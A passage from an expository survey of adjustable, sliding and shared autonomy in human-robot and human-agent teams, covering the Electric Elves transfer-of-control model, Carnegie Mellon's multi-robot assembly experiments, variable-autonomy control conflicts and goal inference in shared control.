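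Bradshaw and colleagues warn about two errors that can be described using these sets. Under-reliance leaves many actions that the machine can perform outside the permitted set, while over-trust permits actions that it can't perform well. Tightening permissions is a sensible response to over-trust, but it may be better to improve the machine or change its surroundings. Changing the surroundings is often easier, as when a person opens a door instead of teaching the robot to open it.

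People can change permissions quickly without rebuilding anything, and the permission settings of current AI agents rely on this. Permissions can allow or forbid an action, and other rules can require an action or waive that requirement. But all of these rules depend on someone working out in advance which situations call for which rule. It is much harder to decide when to hand over a particular decision if the person who should make it may be busy, asleep or out of reach.

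### The Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues list four rules that earlier systems used to determine when a machine should hand over a decision. It should do so if the expected value of handing over is higher than that of acting alone, if it is uncertain, if its mistake could cause significant harm, or if it lacks the ability to decide. All four rules treat the handover as a single event, in which the machine either acts or asks and then waits for an answer.

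The researchers discovered the problem with this approach by using it themselves in Electric Elves, a system of software assistants for a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each user had an assistant called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. The Fridays rescheduled meetings when their users were running late, volunteered them for presentations, ordered their lunches and posted their locations on a web page. They reached their users through workstations, early internet-enabled phones and Palm VII handheld computers, some with GPS receivers attached.

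Friday's hardest regular decision was whether a user would get to a meeting on time. The user normally knew best, but Friday couldn't keep interrupting to ask. If the user was late and Friday sent no message, the other people would be left waiting. If Friday wrongly announced that the user wasn't coming, they might go ahead without someone they needed.

In the first version, each Friday learned its user's preferences from examples. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program, C4.5, turned the answers into two decision trees (branching series of questions). One determined whether Friday should ask the user, and the other what it should do if it acted alone.

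Early tests went well. Then the researchers noticed that once Friday had asked a user for a decision, it would wait forever. Colleagues turned up to meetings and wasted their time because one user hadn't answered. The researchers added a time-out, so that after five minutes without a reply, Friday would make the decision itself. This helped, but when they ran the system around the clock, it failed in some spectacular ways:

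- Milind Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had over-generalised from its training examples.
- David Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give. It had over-generalised again, and acted when the time-out expired.

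The time-out was directly involved in the second and fourth failures. It made Friday decide after five minutes, regardless of whether it could decide well or how much harm a mistake would do. Pynadath's Friday could have postponed the research meeting a little to give him longer to answer, which would have been a nuisance but much better than cancelling it.

The 50 delays had a different cause. That Friday agent was correctly applying a rule it had learned, and each delay was probably reasonable on its own. But the rule did not factor in earlier or later delays, which together added up to about four hours. One long postponement would have been far less irritating. Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent has to plan a whole sequence of steps, including what it will do if nobody answers, and has to account for the inconvenience to everyone who is waiting.

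They acknowledge that the learning program might eventually have learned all the exceptions from examples. But it would have needed a very large number of them, and many examples of what not to do would have been cancelled meetings.

### Transfer-of-control strategies

A transfer-of-control strategy is a planned sequence of two kinds of step. One gives somebody control of a decision. The other, written *D*, changes the agent's arrangements with the rest of the team, usually to allow more time for the decision, for example by postponing a meeting. The agent works through the sequence until whoever has control makes the decision.

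Strategy *A* (for agent) means that the agent decides immediately, and strategy *H* (for human) means that it asks the human and waits indefinitely for an answer. In *H(5)A*, the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides itself. In *HDA*, it asks, postpones the meeting if there is no answer, and decides itself if there is still no answer. The first version of Friday followed *H* whenever it asked, and the time-out changed this to *H(5)A*. The time-out was a good strategy for some decisions, but it was a mistake to use it for all of them.

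To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each, meaning its average value over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. They need to know how good each party's decision would be, how likely the human is to respond at each moment, how the cost of waiting grows, and what a *D* step costs and gains. Let *Q<sub>H</sub>(t)* and *Q<sub>A</sub>(t)* be the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decision at time *t*, *W(t)* the cost of having waited until then, and *P(t)* the probability density of the human's response. The expected utility of asking the human and taking the decision back at time *T* is

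$$EU = \int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_H(t)-W(t)]\,dt + \left(1-\int_0^T P(t)\,dt\right)[Q_A(T)-W(T)]$$

The first part covers the cases in which the human answers in time, and the second part covers the rest.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a decision is worth 4 if the agent makes it and 10 if the human does, minus a penalty for waiting. The human answers within five minutes with probability 0.6, and the penalty is then 1. If there is no answer after five minutes, the penalty is 3. If the agent keeps waiting, the human eventually answers, but the penalty is then 12. A prompt human answer is therefore worth 10 − 1 = 9, a late one 10 − 12 = −2, and a decision the agent makes after five minutes 4 − 3 = 1.

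| Strategy | If the chance of a prompt answer is 0.6 | If it is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 4 | 4 |
| *H* | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × (−2) = 4.6 | 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × (−2) = 0.2 |
| *H(5)A* | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.8 | 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 |

When the human is fairly likely to answer, the agent should ask and then take the decision back. When the human probably won't answer, the agent should decide immediately, even though its decision is much worse than the human's would be. The two strategies are equally good when the probability of an answer is 0.375. The agent's ability and the importance of the decision are the same in both columns, and only the likelihood of an answer differs. None of the four earlier rules accounts for that likelihood unless someone builds it into the expected value.

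In this example, *H(5)A* beats *H* in both columns. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that an agent should eventually take a decision back if, at some point, the expected cost of waiting any longer exceeds the difference in quality between the human's decision and its own. In the example, waiting for the human beyond five minutes would cost another 9 and improve the decision by only 6.

The same result sometimes favours waiting. Suppose that delay does harm at a steady rate and the human is just as likely to answer in any minute as in any other. After an hour, the agent faces the same choice as at the start, apart from harm it can't undo. If it was right to ask the human, it is still right to wait, however much harm the delay has done in total. Taking control back makes sense when each extra minute does more harm than the last, as when a room full of people is losing patience.

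A second result concerns buying time. Suppose that after five minutes without an answer, the agent can postpone the meeting at a cost of 1. This stops the waiting cost from growing for another five minutes, during which the human is as likely to answer as before, and then the agent decides. An answer in this second period is worth 10 − 3 − 1 = 6, and the agent's decision at the end of it is worth 4 − 3 − 1 = 0. With a probability of 0.6, the strategy is worth

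$$0.6 \times 9 + 0.4 \times (0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 0) = 6.84$$

which is about 1 better than *H(5)A*. With a probability of 0.2 or 0.95, postponing the meeting improves on *H(5)A* by only about 0.2. Scerri and colleagues find the same pattern in their own calculations. A postponement is most useful when the chance of a response is neither very low nor very high. Someone who never answers won't use the extra time, and someone who always answers quickly doesn't need it.

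Longer strategies are not necessarily better. Scerri and colleagues prove that for any number of postponements there is some situation in which exactly that many is best, and the best number is often zero. They also computed the best strategy for each of a set of randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. About 70% of these strategies included more than one transfer of control. When waiting did little harm, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most competent party permanently. When the harm from waiting grew quickly, it was usually best to give that party one brief chance and then act. Longer strategies were mostly useful between these extremes.

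### Friday's second version

Friday couldn't fix its strategy in advance, because its user moved around. The researchers estimated that users took about five minutes on average to answer a message on a workstation, but about an hour on a Palm. They therefore built the second version on a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step choices in which each action leads to new situations with certain probabilities and brings certain rewards or penalties. Standard methods can then compute the best action for every situation. The model of a single meeting had 2,800 situations, which differed in such things as the time, the user's location, and how often Friday had already postponed the meeting. The penalties effectively ruled out a fourth postponement.

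About ten people used Electric Elves between June and December 2000, and their Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed. Friday usually made at least half of those delays without asking, and people made the rest. The Fridays also ran auctions to choose who would present at research meetings. Software chose the presenter in five of the seven auctions that Scerri and colleagues report, and a person chose in the other two because of special circumstances such as a visitor.

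Friday did not repeat any of the four big mistakes. It now chose one long postponement over a series of short ones because the series carried a higher penalty, and it asked before cancelling a meeting because the penalty for a wrong cancellation was so high. Its remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. Group members ordered lunch through Friday so often that the owner of a local Subway suggested marketing to computers, and they sent each other very few emails about late meetings.

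This result is encouraging, but it doesn't come from a controlled comparison. The people who built the system were among its users, and they judged the results. Besides the ability to plan, the second version had hand-written penalties for bad outcomes and a limit on postponements, and that limit alone would have prevented a meeting from being delayed 50 times. The deployment shows that agents using planned strategies can be good enough for daily use, but it is weaker evidence about how much of the improvement came from the planning.

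The users adapted to Friday as well. Some disliked having their locations posted on the web all the time. Others started arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday decided that they were late and postponed the meeting. Friday was meant to fit the schedule around its users, but to some extent they were changing their behavior to suit it. Counting only how often people gave Friday instructions would not capture this change.

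Scerri and colleagues also checked whether Friday's behaviour matched their theory. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the expected utility was 14.8 if Friday decided alone, 41.9 if it asked the user and later took the decision back, and −277 if it asked and waited indefinitely. If the user was away from the department, the expected utility of waiting indefinitely was around −60 million. That figure mostly reflects the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, but the ranking fits the researchers' experience with the first version. For a large meeting at which an absent user had only a passive role, asking was no better than deciding alone, because the user was so unlikely to answer in time. Friday's choices agreed closely with the theory, apart from the postponements with which it began in four of the six cases.

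In one experiment, they varied the penalty for rescheduling a meeting, counted the situations in which Friday would ask its user, and found a pattern they hadn't seen reported before. Friday asked most often when the penalty was moderate. If the penalty is small, a mistake does little harm, so Friday can reschedule without asking. If it is very large, rescheduling is clearly the wrong choice. In between, the right choice is unclear, so the user's opinion is worth an interruption. The number of questions also rose and then fell when they varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting. At the high end, though, Friday acted alone because waiting for an answer would have done too much harm, not because its own decision was good.

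So higher stakes don't always mean that a machine should consult people more. They are a reason to ask when the main danger is a wrong decision, but they can be a reason not to ask when the main danger is delay, even if the machine is likely to decide badly. NASA's distant spacecraft had to act without waiting for Earth for much the same reason.

Scerri and colleagues also applied the model to neglect tolerance. In 2001, Michael Goodrich and others had tested four control systems for teleoperated robots and found that the more autonomous ones lost less performance when their operators neglected them. Scerri and colleagues represented each system as a strategy and calculated curves of the same general shape. Since they already knew the results when they chose how to represent the systems, the match shows that the model can fit those results but not that it could have predicted them.

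Sometimes a fixed time-out is enough. Friday's auctions were so similar that one strategy was always about right, so the researchers replaced the general program with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader and then decided. In a test on records of three real auctions, the two versions closed the bidding at nearly the same time. Fixed time-outs work well when the chance of an answer and the harm from waiting vary little between decisions. They failed for meetings because the chance of an answer changed as users moved around, and waiting did much more harm for big meetings than for small ones.

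### Rules that users set for Friday

After using Friday for a while, some people wanted more say in when it could decide for them. Someone who was always at their desk before a meeting, for instance, knew they would answer if Friday asked, but the researchers might have had to observe that person for months to estimate this. The researchers couldn't expect users to write down probabilities and costs, so they gave them a tool for entering simple constraints.

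A user could forbid Friday from bringing about a certain situation or from taking a certain action in it, or require it to do either. Some users forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. In certain situations, others forbade it from doing anything except ask, in effect keeping the decision for themselves. In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, prohibitions change Friday's permissions and requirements change its obligations.

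The program enforced these rules as absolute limits and did not weigh them against other considerations. If a user's rules forbade every action in some situation, Friday had to avoid earlier actions that might lead to it. For example, a rule that applied five minutes before a meeting could change what Friday did an hour before.

The users' rules, taken together, gave the researchers ten different ones. These eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in the version of the problem the researchers tested, and cut the average number of allowed actions in the rest from about 3.3 to 2.5. With fewer options to consider, computing Friday's plan took 28% less time, and 53% less in the largest version of the problem. No single user was able or willing to supply as many as ten rules, so Friday still had a lot to work out for itself.

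Under *H(5)A*, the human controls the decision only until the agent takes it back. The agent's designer chooses the penalties that determine when this happens, and the user may never see them. If those penalties are wrong, the agent can take back decisions too soon even while following its best strategy. The model favors the human by assuming that a user who answers is always correct, but it also relies on the designer's estimate of how bad it is to keep colleagues waiting. A constraint such as "always ask me about this" holds whether or not the estimates are right. However, colleagues may then wait for an answer that never comes, which is the problem that led the researchers to add a time-out.

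The model also covers only one decision at a time. An agent may have several questions for the same person, and each new question makes a prompt answer to the others less likely. Two agents may interrupt their users about the same meeting when one answer would do. Scerri and colleagues left both problems for later work. They become pressing when one operator has to help several robots through a long job, such as assembling a structure, where any robot may get stuck at any step.

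## Sliding autonomy: moving control back and forth during a task

Sliding autonomy is adjustable autonomy in which control moves back and forth between person and machine during a task, often for small parts of it. Sellner, Heger and colleagues (2006) use the term in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* for how an operator helps a team of construction robots. They acknowledge in a footnote that Dorais and colleagues meant the same thing by "adjustable autonomy", but they avoid that phrase because they feel it suggests a level of autonomy fixed before the task starts.

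Earlier definitions don't support this. The one by Dorais and colleagues already covered changes during operation. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 1999 symposium on the subject also defined adjustable autonomy as dynamically adjusting an agent's autonomy to suit the situation.

*A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2024) adds to the confusion by using "adjustable" for systems in which only people can change the level of autonomy and "sliding" for those in which only the machine can. Under that convention, one of the two forms of sliding autonomy that Sellner and colleagues tested wouldn't count as sliding, because the operator could also step in. It is simpler to treat sliding autonomy as a kind of adjustable autonomy and to use the term when the parts of the task that change hands are small.

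### Acting and monitoring

Sellner and colleagues, working at Carnegie Mellon University with NASA funding, hoped that robots would eventually assemble solar power arrays in ordit while a few people on Earth oversaw them. The group had already used three robots to dock both ends of a hanging beam. Brookshire, Singh and Simmons (2004) concluded in *Preliminary Results in Sliding Autonomy for Assembly by Coordinated Teams* that even this task could go wrong in too many ways for programmers to prepare the robots for all of them.

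The next job was a square frame made of four beams and four connectors. A robot called the Roving Eye carried the team's cameras, the Crane held each connector still, and the Mobile Manipulator pushed the beams in. The connectors stood on casters to roughly imitate conditions in space, so they rolled away unless braced.

The software divided nearly every task into an action part, doing the work, and a monitoring part, deciding whether the work had succeeded or failed. The operator could take either part while the robots kept the other. If a vacuum cleaner worked this way, it might scrub a stain while its owner watched through its camera and told it when the stain was gone.

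The robots were good at pushing a beam into a connector but bad at telling when it was in, because the final gap was about the size of the error in the Roving Eye's measurements. The operator could take over the monitoring and look for other clues in the video. Searching worked better with the roles reversed. The robots found objects by their bar codes, and when the Roving Eye lost sight of one, it scanned the area in a blind grid pattern. A person had a better idea of where to point the camera but couldn't easily tell when the software had recognised a bar code. So the operator moved the camera, while the software kept control of the robot's wheels and signalled when the search had succeeded.

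The other robots also have to keep working while a person controls one robot. If the operator steers the Crane, the Roving Eye continues to watch it, and the Mobile Manipulator approaches with its beam once the connector is secure. This works as long as the operator roughly follows the plan. In *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly*, Simmons, Singh and colleagues list what can go wrong when the operator hands control back. The operator may have given up, done extra tasks, or finished the job in a way that breaks an assumption the software relies on.

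More recent systems try to infer the operator's intention. The one in *I See What You Want* (2026) predicts it from the visual record of a teleoperated movement, so that the robot can finish the movement itself. On average, operators teleoperated for 35% less time than when one general-purpose GPT model made the prediction, and 40% less than with another. One advantage was that the system took at most 0.81 seconds per request on average, while the GPT models took about two to three and a half. Many of the movements lasted only a few seconds, so a slow prediction could be out of date when it arrived.

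### When a robot should ask for help

Sellner and colleagues compared system initiative, in which the operator could intervene only when the robots asked for help, with mixed initiative, in which the operator could also intervene without being asked. System initiative suits an operator who is busy with other work, while mixed initiative is useful only if the operator is watching the robots.

In both regimes the robots needed a rule for when to ask. A fixed rule such as "try twice, then ask" ignores differences between tasks and between operators. The researchers instead had the software compare the expected time to finish if the robot makes the next attempt with the expected time if the operator does. Suppose the robot has already failed *i* times and the operator *j* times. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that the robot's next attempt succeeds, *s<sub>i</sub>* the average time a successful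 attempt takes, and *f<sub>i</sub>* the average time a failed one takes. The expected time if the robot goes next is

$$R_{i,j} = p_i s_i + (1-p_i)\,(f_i + E_{i+1,j})$$

The expected time if the operator goes next, *H<sub>i,j</sub>*, has the same form with the operator's figures. The task goes to whichever is quicker:

$$E_{i,j} = \min(R_{i,j},\, H_{i,j})$$

The rule is recursive, because the cost of a failure includes the best way of continuing after it.

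Suppose that a robot has a 0.75 chance of docking a beam, and that an attempt takes 3 minutes if it succeeds and 6 if it fails. The operator always succeeds, in 6 minutes. If the robot goes first and the operator takes over after a failure, the expected time is

$$0.75 \times 3 + 0.25 \times (6 + 6) = 5.25 \text{ minutes}$$

This beats the operator's 6 minutes, so the robot should try. If it fails and its chance of success on the next attempt drops to 0.4, another attempt has an expected time of

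$$0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times (6 + 6) = 8.4 \text{ minutes}$$

and the operator should take over. With these times, the robot should go next only if its chance of success is above two thirds, even though it works twice as fast as the operator when nothing goes wrong.

The software estimated the figures from earlier attempts and grouped them by the number of previous failures, because a robot that had failed once was more likely to fail again. Novice operators got faster with practice, so their times needed different treatment. In experiments reported in *User Modelling for Principled Sliding Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Sellner, Simmons and Singh, 2005), a logarithmic learning curve best predicted their later performance. After about 15 to 20 attempts at a task, the software treated the operator as an expert and used ordinary averages.

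Sellner and colleagues found three weaknesses in the rule. The most serious was that an operator couldn't effectively hand a task back, because the software repeated its calculation, usually got the same answer, and returned the task to the operator. They considered letting operators refuse a task or make the robot try next. The software, however, could take a task back if the operator's attempt ran far beyond the usual time, which counted as a failure. Since operators rarely gave up control voluntarily, this was the software's main way of regaining it.

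The rule can also misjudge who is better. If the robot gives up just before the end, the operator finishes in seconds and looks very fast in the records. Finally, the software didn't track how busy the operator was, so several robots could ask one person for help at once. Adding the operator's expected delay to *H* fixes this. In the example, a robot with a 0.6 chance of success should ask an operator who is free (6 minutes, against 6.6 for trying again). But if asking always means a three-minute wait, the robot should try again itself (7.8 minutes, against 9 for asking).

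These equations count only the time lost to a failure. That is reasonable if the robot can pull a beam out and try again, but not if it might bend the beam. Sellner and colleagues suggest adding the cost of labour, hardware and repairs. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) develops a more general rule that compares the expected future costs of human and machine control. The rule includes the cost of switching and the operator's tendency to override the machine, so a tired or trusting operator may leave the machine in control for longer than an alert one.

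Software can also learn when to ask for help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), robots that used a learned policy to decide when to alert their operator covered significantly more ground while exploring an area than robots that never sent alerts or sent them at a fixed threshold. They also sent fewer alerts than the fixed-threshold robots. When a robot was doing badly on its own, the policy sent alerts more often if it predicted that help would work.

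That prediction matters because people don't always do better than the robot. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised simulated robots and tended to step in when progress stalled. Their actions were better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the task. Sellner and colleagues' rule is safer here than the Electric Elves model because it accounts for the operator's failures as well as the robot's.

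### Speed, reliability and workload

In their first experiment, Sellner and colleagues compared the two sliding regimes with full autonomy and full teleoperation. They had wanted to use newcomers as operators, but after 14 hours of training the newcomers were still three times slower than experts, so two project members took their place. Each assembled one side of the square 12 times by teleoperation, 16 times under system initiative and 20 times under mixed initiative, in random order. The robots also did 24 runs with full autonomy.

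The operators sat facing away from the robots and had a camera view, a diagram of the parts and a puck-shaped controller. Under system initiative, their screens stayed off and they worked on something else until a sound signaled that the robots needed help. After each run, they rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that covers effort, frustration, and mental and physical demand.

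| Regime | Average time per side | Success rate | Operator's workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 7.3 minutes | 75% | No operator |
| System initiative | At most 8.2 minutes | Generally higher, but not for one operator | Low for one operator, high for the other |
| Mixed initiative | At most 8.2 minutes | Generally higher again | About half that of teleoperation |
| Teleoperation | 12.2 to 15.2 minutes, depending on the operator | 96% | Highest |

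Heger and Singh (2006), in *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks*, report that sliding autonomy was nearly as fast as full autonomy and took much less time and effort than teleoperation, though the times cover only successful runs. Its reliability came close to that of teleoperation, as their mathematical model of the team had predicted.

The difference in reliability compounds over the four sides of a square. If the sides succeed or fail independently, a team with a 75% success rate per side completes about 32% of squares, and a team with 96% completes about 85%. But the evidence for the difference is thin, with six failures in 24 runs under full autonomy and one in 24 under teleoperation. The speed advantage of sliding autonomy is much clearer, since even the slower of its average times was well below the faster operator's average under teleoperation.

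The experiment can't show who should have the initiative, because the operators had another task under system initiative but watched constantly under mixed initiative. Any difference could come from where their attention was. One operator was slightly slower under mixed initiative, perhaps from stepping in when the robots would have been faster alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

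The same operator's success rate was no higher under system initiative than under full autonomy. A robot can ask for help only if it notices that something is wrong, so system initiative adds little when most failures go undetected.

Sellner and colleagues had expected system initiative to involve the least work. One operator did report a low workload, but the other found it frustrating. The researchers attribute this to the rule that gives tasks to whoever does them faster, which means a skilled operator is called back almost as soon as they return to their own work. They therefore recommend mixed initiative for very skilled operators, who can then manage their own workload better, and system initiative when a few people must look after many teams. Simmons and colleagues later summarised the results as showing much lower workloads for operators who didn't have to watch constantly, without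 mentioning the frustrated operator.

### Catching up after an interruption

Before taking control, an operator who has been doing something else has to work out what is happening, which researchers call regaining situational awareness. The more robots there are, the more the operator will have forgotten about any one of them. Sellner and colleagues' software kept a recording of the last few seconds and replayed it when a robot asked for help.

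An experiment with 32 people tested what the recording should contain. Between trials, participants played a video game to simulate being busy elsewhere. In each trial, they watched a recording of an attempted docking and chose which of seven errors had made the robot ask for help. The recording was either a still image or a video lasting 5, 10 or 20 seconds. It appeared in one of four displays: the Roving Eye's view alone, that view with a diagram of the beam and connector, that view with two other camera views, or all of these together. Each person tried four of the 16 combinations of length and display, six times each.

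People answered fastest with 5 to 10 seconds of the Roving Eye's video and the diagram. They were most accurate with 20 seconds, and with the extra camera views. But accuracy didn't differ by a statistically significant amount between 10 and 20 seconds, and *Attaining Situational Awareness for Sliding Autonomy* (Sellner, Hiatt and colleagues, 2006) gives 10 seconds of three video feeds as the most accurate option.

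People were slow to answer with the 20-second recording partly because the clock started with the recording and nobody could answer until it ended. The result for the still image is more informative, because the image took no time to play, yet people were slower with it than with 5 or 10 seconds of recording, presumably because they had to work out how the robots had got there. The researchers also timed only the diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis could lead the operator to fix the wrong problem, which would easily waste more time than a quicker diagnosis saved.

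### Variable autonomy and conflicts over control

Much of this research is now called "variable autonomy". Reinmund and colleagues reviewed 42 papers and define the term as a robot's level of autonomy varying during operation in response to changes in context. They use it to connect work published as traded control and as adaptive, adjustable, sliding or dynamic autonomy. The term is useful for finding that work, but it doesn't specify who may change the level.

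Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested exactly that. Their search-and-rescue robot could be in either of two modes, teleoperation or autonomous navigation. A program compared the robot's forward speed with the speed an ideal planner would choose, and kept a running average of the shortfall:

$$E_t = 0.06\,e_t + 0.94\,E_{t-1}$$

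Here *e<sub>t</sub>* is the current shortfall and *E<sub>t</sub>* is the average. The program switched modes when the average was large, regardless of who was driving, unless the robot was reversing. The small weight on the current shortfall kept the program from reacting to every brief slowdown.

In a simulated arena, the researchers made navigation harder for the robot by adding noise to its laser sensor, and distracted the operator with puzzles about rotated objects. They later used a real robot in a university building, with stuffed animals as the victims. They measured workload with the same questionnaire that Sellner and colleagues used.

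| Who could switch modes | Simulation, 16 people | Real robot, 12 people |
|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 418.5 seconds, workload 43.6 | 327.9 seconds, workload 25.9 |
| Program only | 392.3 seconds, workload 28.9 | Not tested |
| Either | 374.2 seconds, workload 33.2 | 349.5 seconds, workload 29.9 |
| Nobody (teleoperation) | Not tested | 366.3 seconds, workload 38.9 |

In the simulation, people did best when both they and the program could switch. But they had done the operator-only runs seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The program made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run, so it may have helped mainly by making people feel free to concentrate on the puzzles. One participant said a neglected robot would at least do "something meaningful".

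With the real robot, the version in which only the operator could switch modes was clearly faster than teleoperation, while the version in which the program could also switch wasn't reliably different from the other two. Chiou and colleagues attribute this to conflicts over control. For example, some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, and the program, which measured progress toward a destination, treated the detour as poor performance and switched modes. Operators made about 11.7 switches per run when the program could also switch, compared with 9.1 when it couldn't, as one would expect if they were undoing some of its decisions.

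*Negotiating Control* (2024) proposes settling such conflicts by having the operator and robot negotiate the level of autonomy through an interface while the robot runs. The operator could then explain the detour, but negotiating takes attention that a busy operator may not have.

Control that shifts unexpectedly also makes it harder to say who is responsible for an accident. Reinmund and colleagues raise this problem with care robots that help older people with their medication. Someone with dementia may need the robot to do more as the condition gets worse. They could miss medication if the robot has too little autonomy, or lose their sense of independence if it has too much. Reinmund and colleagues found almost no qualitative research on how people experience robots whose autonomy changes.

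### Levels in between

Most of these systems switch between a few settings. In 2005, Munjal Desai and Holly Yanco published a different design, sliding scale autonomy, which blends the operator's commands with the robot's to create new levels between the preset ones while the robot is running. An operator can then get slightly more help without handing over the steering entirely. With the assembly robots, by contrast, either the operator or the software controlled each part of a task, and dividing the work into small parts allowed finer adjustments to who controlled what.

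Koczy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Body, Two Minds* that control which changes with the phase of a task may be easier to understand than continuous blending, because users know when the robot is acting on its own. They built a robotic hand worn on the forearm. When the wearer moves it near a tool, the hand grasps the tool by itself and announces the grasp. The wearer then nods to operate the tool, and can shake their head at any time to make the hand let go.

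In a trial, 44 people used the hand for five jobs, including drilling and scooping ice cream. Their average time for the set fell from 306 seconds on the first attempt to 251 on the second and 235 on the third. The success rate rose from 84.5% to 89.1%, which could be chance. They rated the spoken announcements highest of the hand's components, at 6.14 out of 7. Koczy and colleagues didn't test a version with blended commands, so the trial shows that people can quickly learn to work with these handovers, but not whether the handovers are better than blending.

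## Shared autonomy: person and machine acting on the same task

In shared autonomy, a person and a machine both contribute to the same task. The broad sense includes taking turns, as the assembly robots and their operators did. In the narrow sense, both act at the same moment, for example when a person steers a robot arm toward a cup with a joystick while software corrects the arm's path. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, trace this kind of help to 1963, when R. Goertz proposed radioactive-material manipulators that could turn a crank even if the operator's movements were imprecise.

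Many researchers now want to help people with motor impairments use a robot arm to pick things up and feed themselves. A joystick often controls fewer directions of movement than the arm has, and its signal can be noisy. Steering the arm without help is therefore tedious, and some tasks are impossible.

### Shared autonomy and shared control

Merkt, Yang and colleagues (2017) use "shared autonomy" in the broad sense. In their system, an operator gives a robot high-level objectives, and the robot plans and carries out the movements. The robot hands control back if it gets stuck or can't guarantee safety. The operator can also take over at any time and let the robot resume later. This arrangement could equally be called sliding autonomy.

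A person and a machine can also share perception instead of movement. Pitzer, Styer and colleagues (2011), in *Towards Perceptual Shared Autonomy for Robotic Mobile Manipulation*, describe a system that prompts a human operator to identify objects the robot doesn't recognise or can't find. In experiments with a PR2, a two-armed wheeled robot, the robot worked more reliably with this help than alone. The operator supplies information, one of the resources on Castelfranchi's list, and the robot handles the objects.

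Shared control is a narrower idea. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) defines it as cooperation between user and robot at the control level, meaning over the movement commands. The joystick example is shared control, but Pitzer and colleagues' system isn't. *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues, 2021) defines the distinction differently, with shared autonomy as the way of designing a shared-control system that lets it adapt its level of autonomy. Under that definition, a system that always took half of its command from the person and half from software would be shared control but not shared autonomy.

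Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) review shared control and shared autonomy together in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, as one field that is over 40 years old and now produces hundreds of new methods a year. The distinction matters little for most current systems, because they both act on movement commands and vary the machine's share of them.

### Inferring the goal

*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) divides shared control into estimating what the person intends, planning a movement, and blending that movement with the person's command. Dragan and Srinivasa prefer inferring the goal from the person's movements to having the person name it or click on it, because inferring it is often faster and more natural, and lets the person switch to another object halfway.

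The usual tool is Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each possible goal *g* as the person's inputs arrive:

$$P(g \mid \text{inputs}) = \frac{P(\text{inputs} \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(\text{inputs} \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

*P(g)* is how likely the goal was before the person did anything. *P(inputs | g)* comes from a model of how people steer toward that goal. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people roughly minimise some cost, such as the length of the path, and that a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. With a few simplifications, the calculation then depends on how much of a detour the person has made. Let *S* be the starting point, *U* the current position and *C* the cost of the best path between two points:

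$$P(g \mid \text{path so far}) \propto P(g)\, e^{-[C(U \to g) - C(S \to g)]}$$

Suppose one cup is 40 cm from the robot's hand and another is 60 cm away. After moving 20 cm, the hand is 30 cm from the near cup and 41 cm from the far one. A person heading for the near cup would have made a detour of 10 cm, because the path would total 50 cm instead of 40. The detour for the far cup is only 1 cm. If every 5 cm of path adds 1 to the cost and the cups were equally likely at the start, the far cup now has a probability of about 0.86. A rule that picks the nearest object would still choose the near cup.

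Dragan and Srinivasa applied both rules to recorded movements from their user study, and the path-based rule identified the correct object for much more of each movement. The target was always the farther object, which put the nearest-object rule at a disadvantage, but they report that the path-based rule would still do better after a generous correction. The path-based rule is poor at distinguishing two objects that are in line with the starting point. Both stay equally likely until the hand reaches the nearer one, and a slight wobble on the way makes the farther one seem more likely.

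The calculation must also exclude the robot's own contribution. If the software moved the hand toward the near cup and then counted that movement as evidence, the probability it assigned to that cup would keep rising. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) therefore computes the probabilities from the person's inputs alone.

### Blending two commands

Once the system has a likely goal, it plans its own movement toward it. Dragan and Srinivasa combine this with the person's command by a weighted average:

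$$\text{command} = (1-a) \times \text{human} + a \times \text{machine}$$

When *a* is 0, the person is teleoperating the robot. When *a* is 1, the machine has full control.

Suppose a blue cup is ahead on the left, a red cup is ahead on the right, and the person wants the blue one. The ideal command is 4 cm/s forward and 3 cm/s to the left, but the person's joystick signal is only 1 cm/s to the left. The system's own command is 3 cm/s to the left if it infers that the person wants the blue cup, and 3 cm/s to the right if it infers the red one. Forward speed is 4 cm/s in every command, so the table shows only the sideways speed.

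| *a* | Goal inferred correctly (blue) | Goal inferred wrongly (red) | Leftward push needed to stop the drift toward red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 cm/s left | 0.6 cm/s left | 0.3 cm/s |
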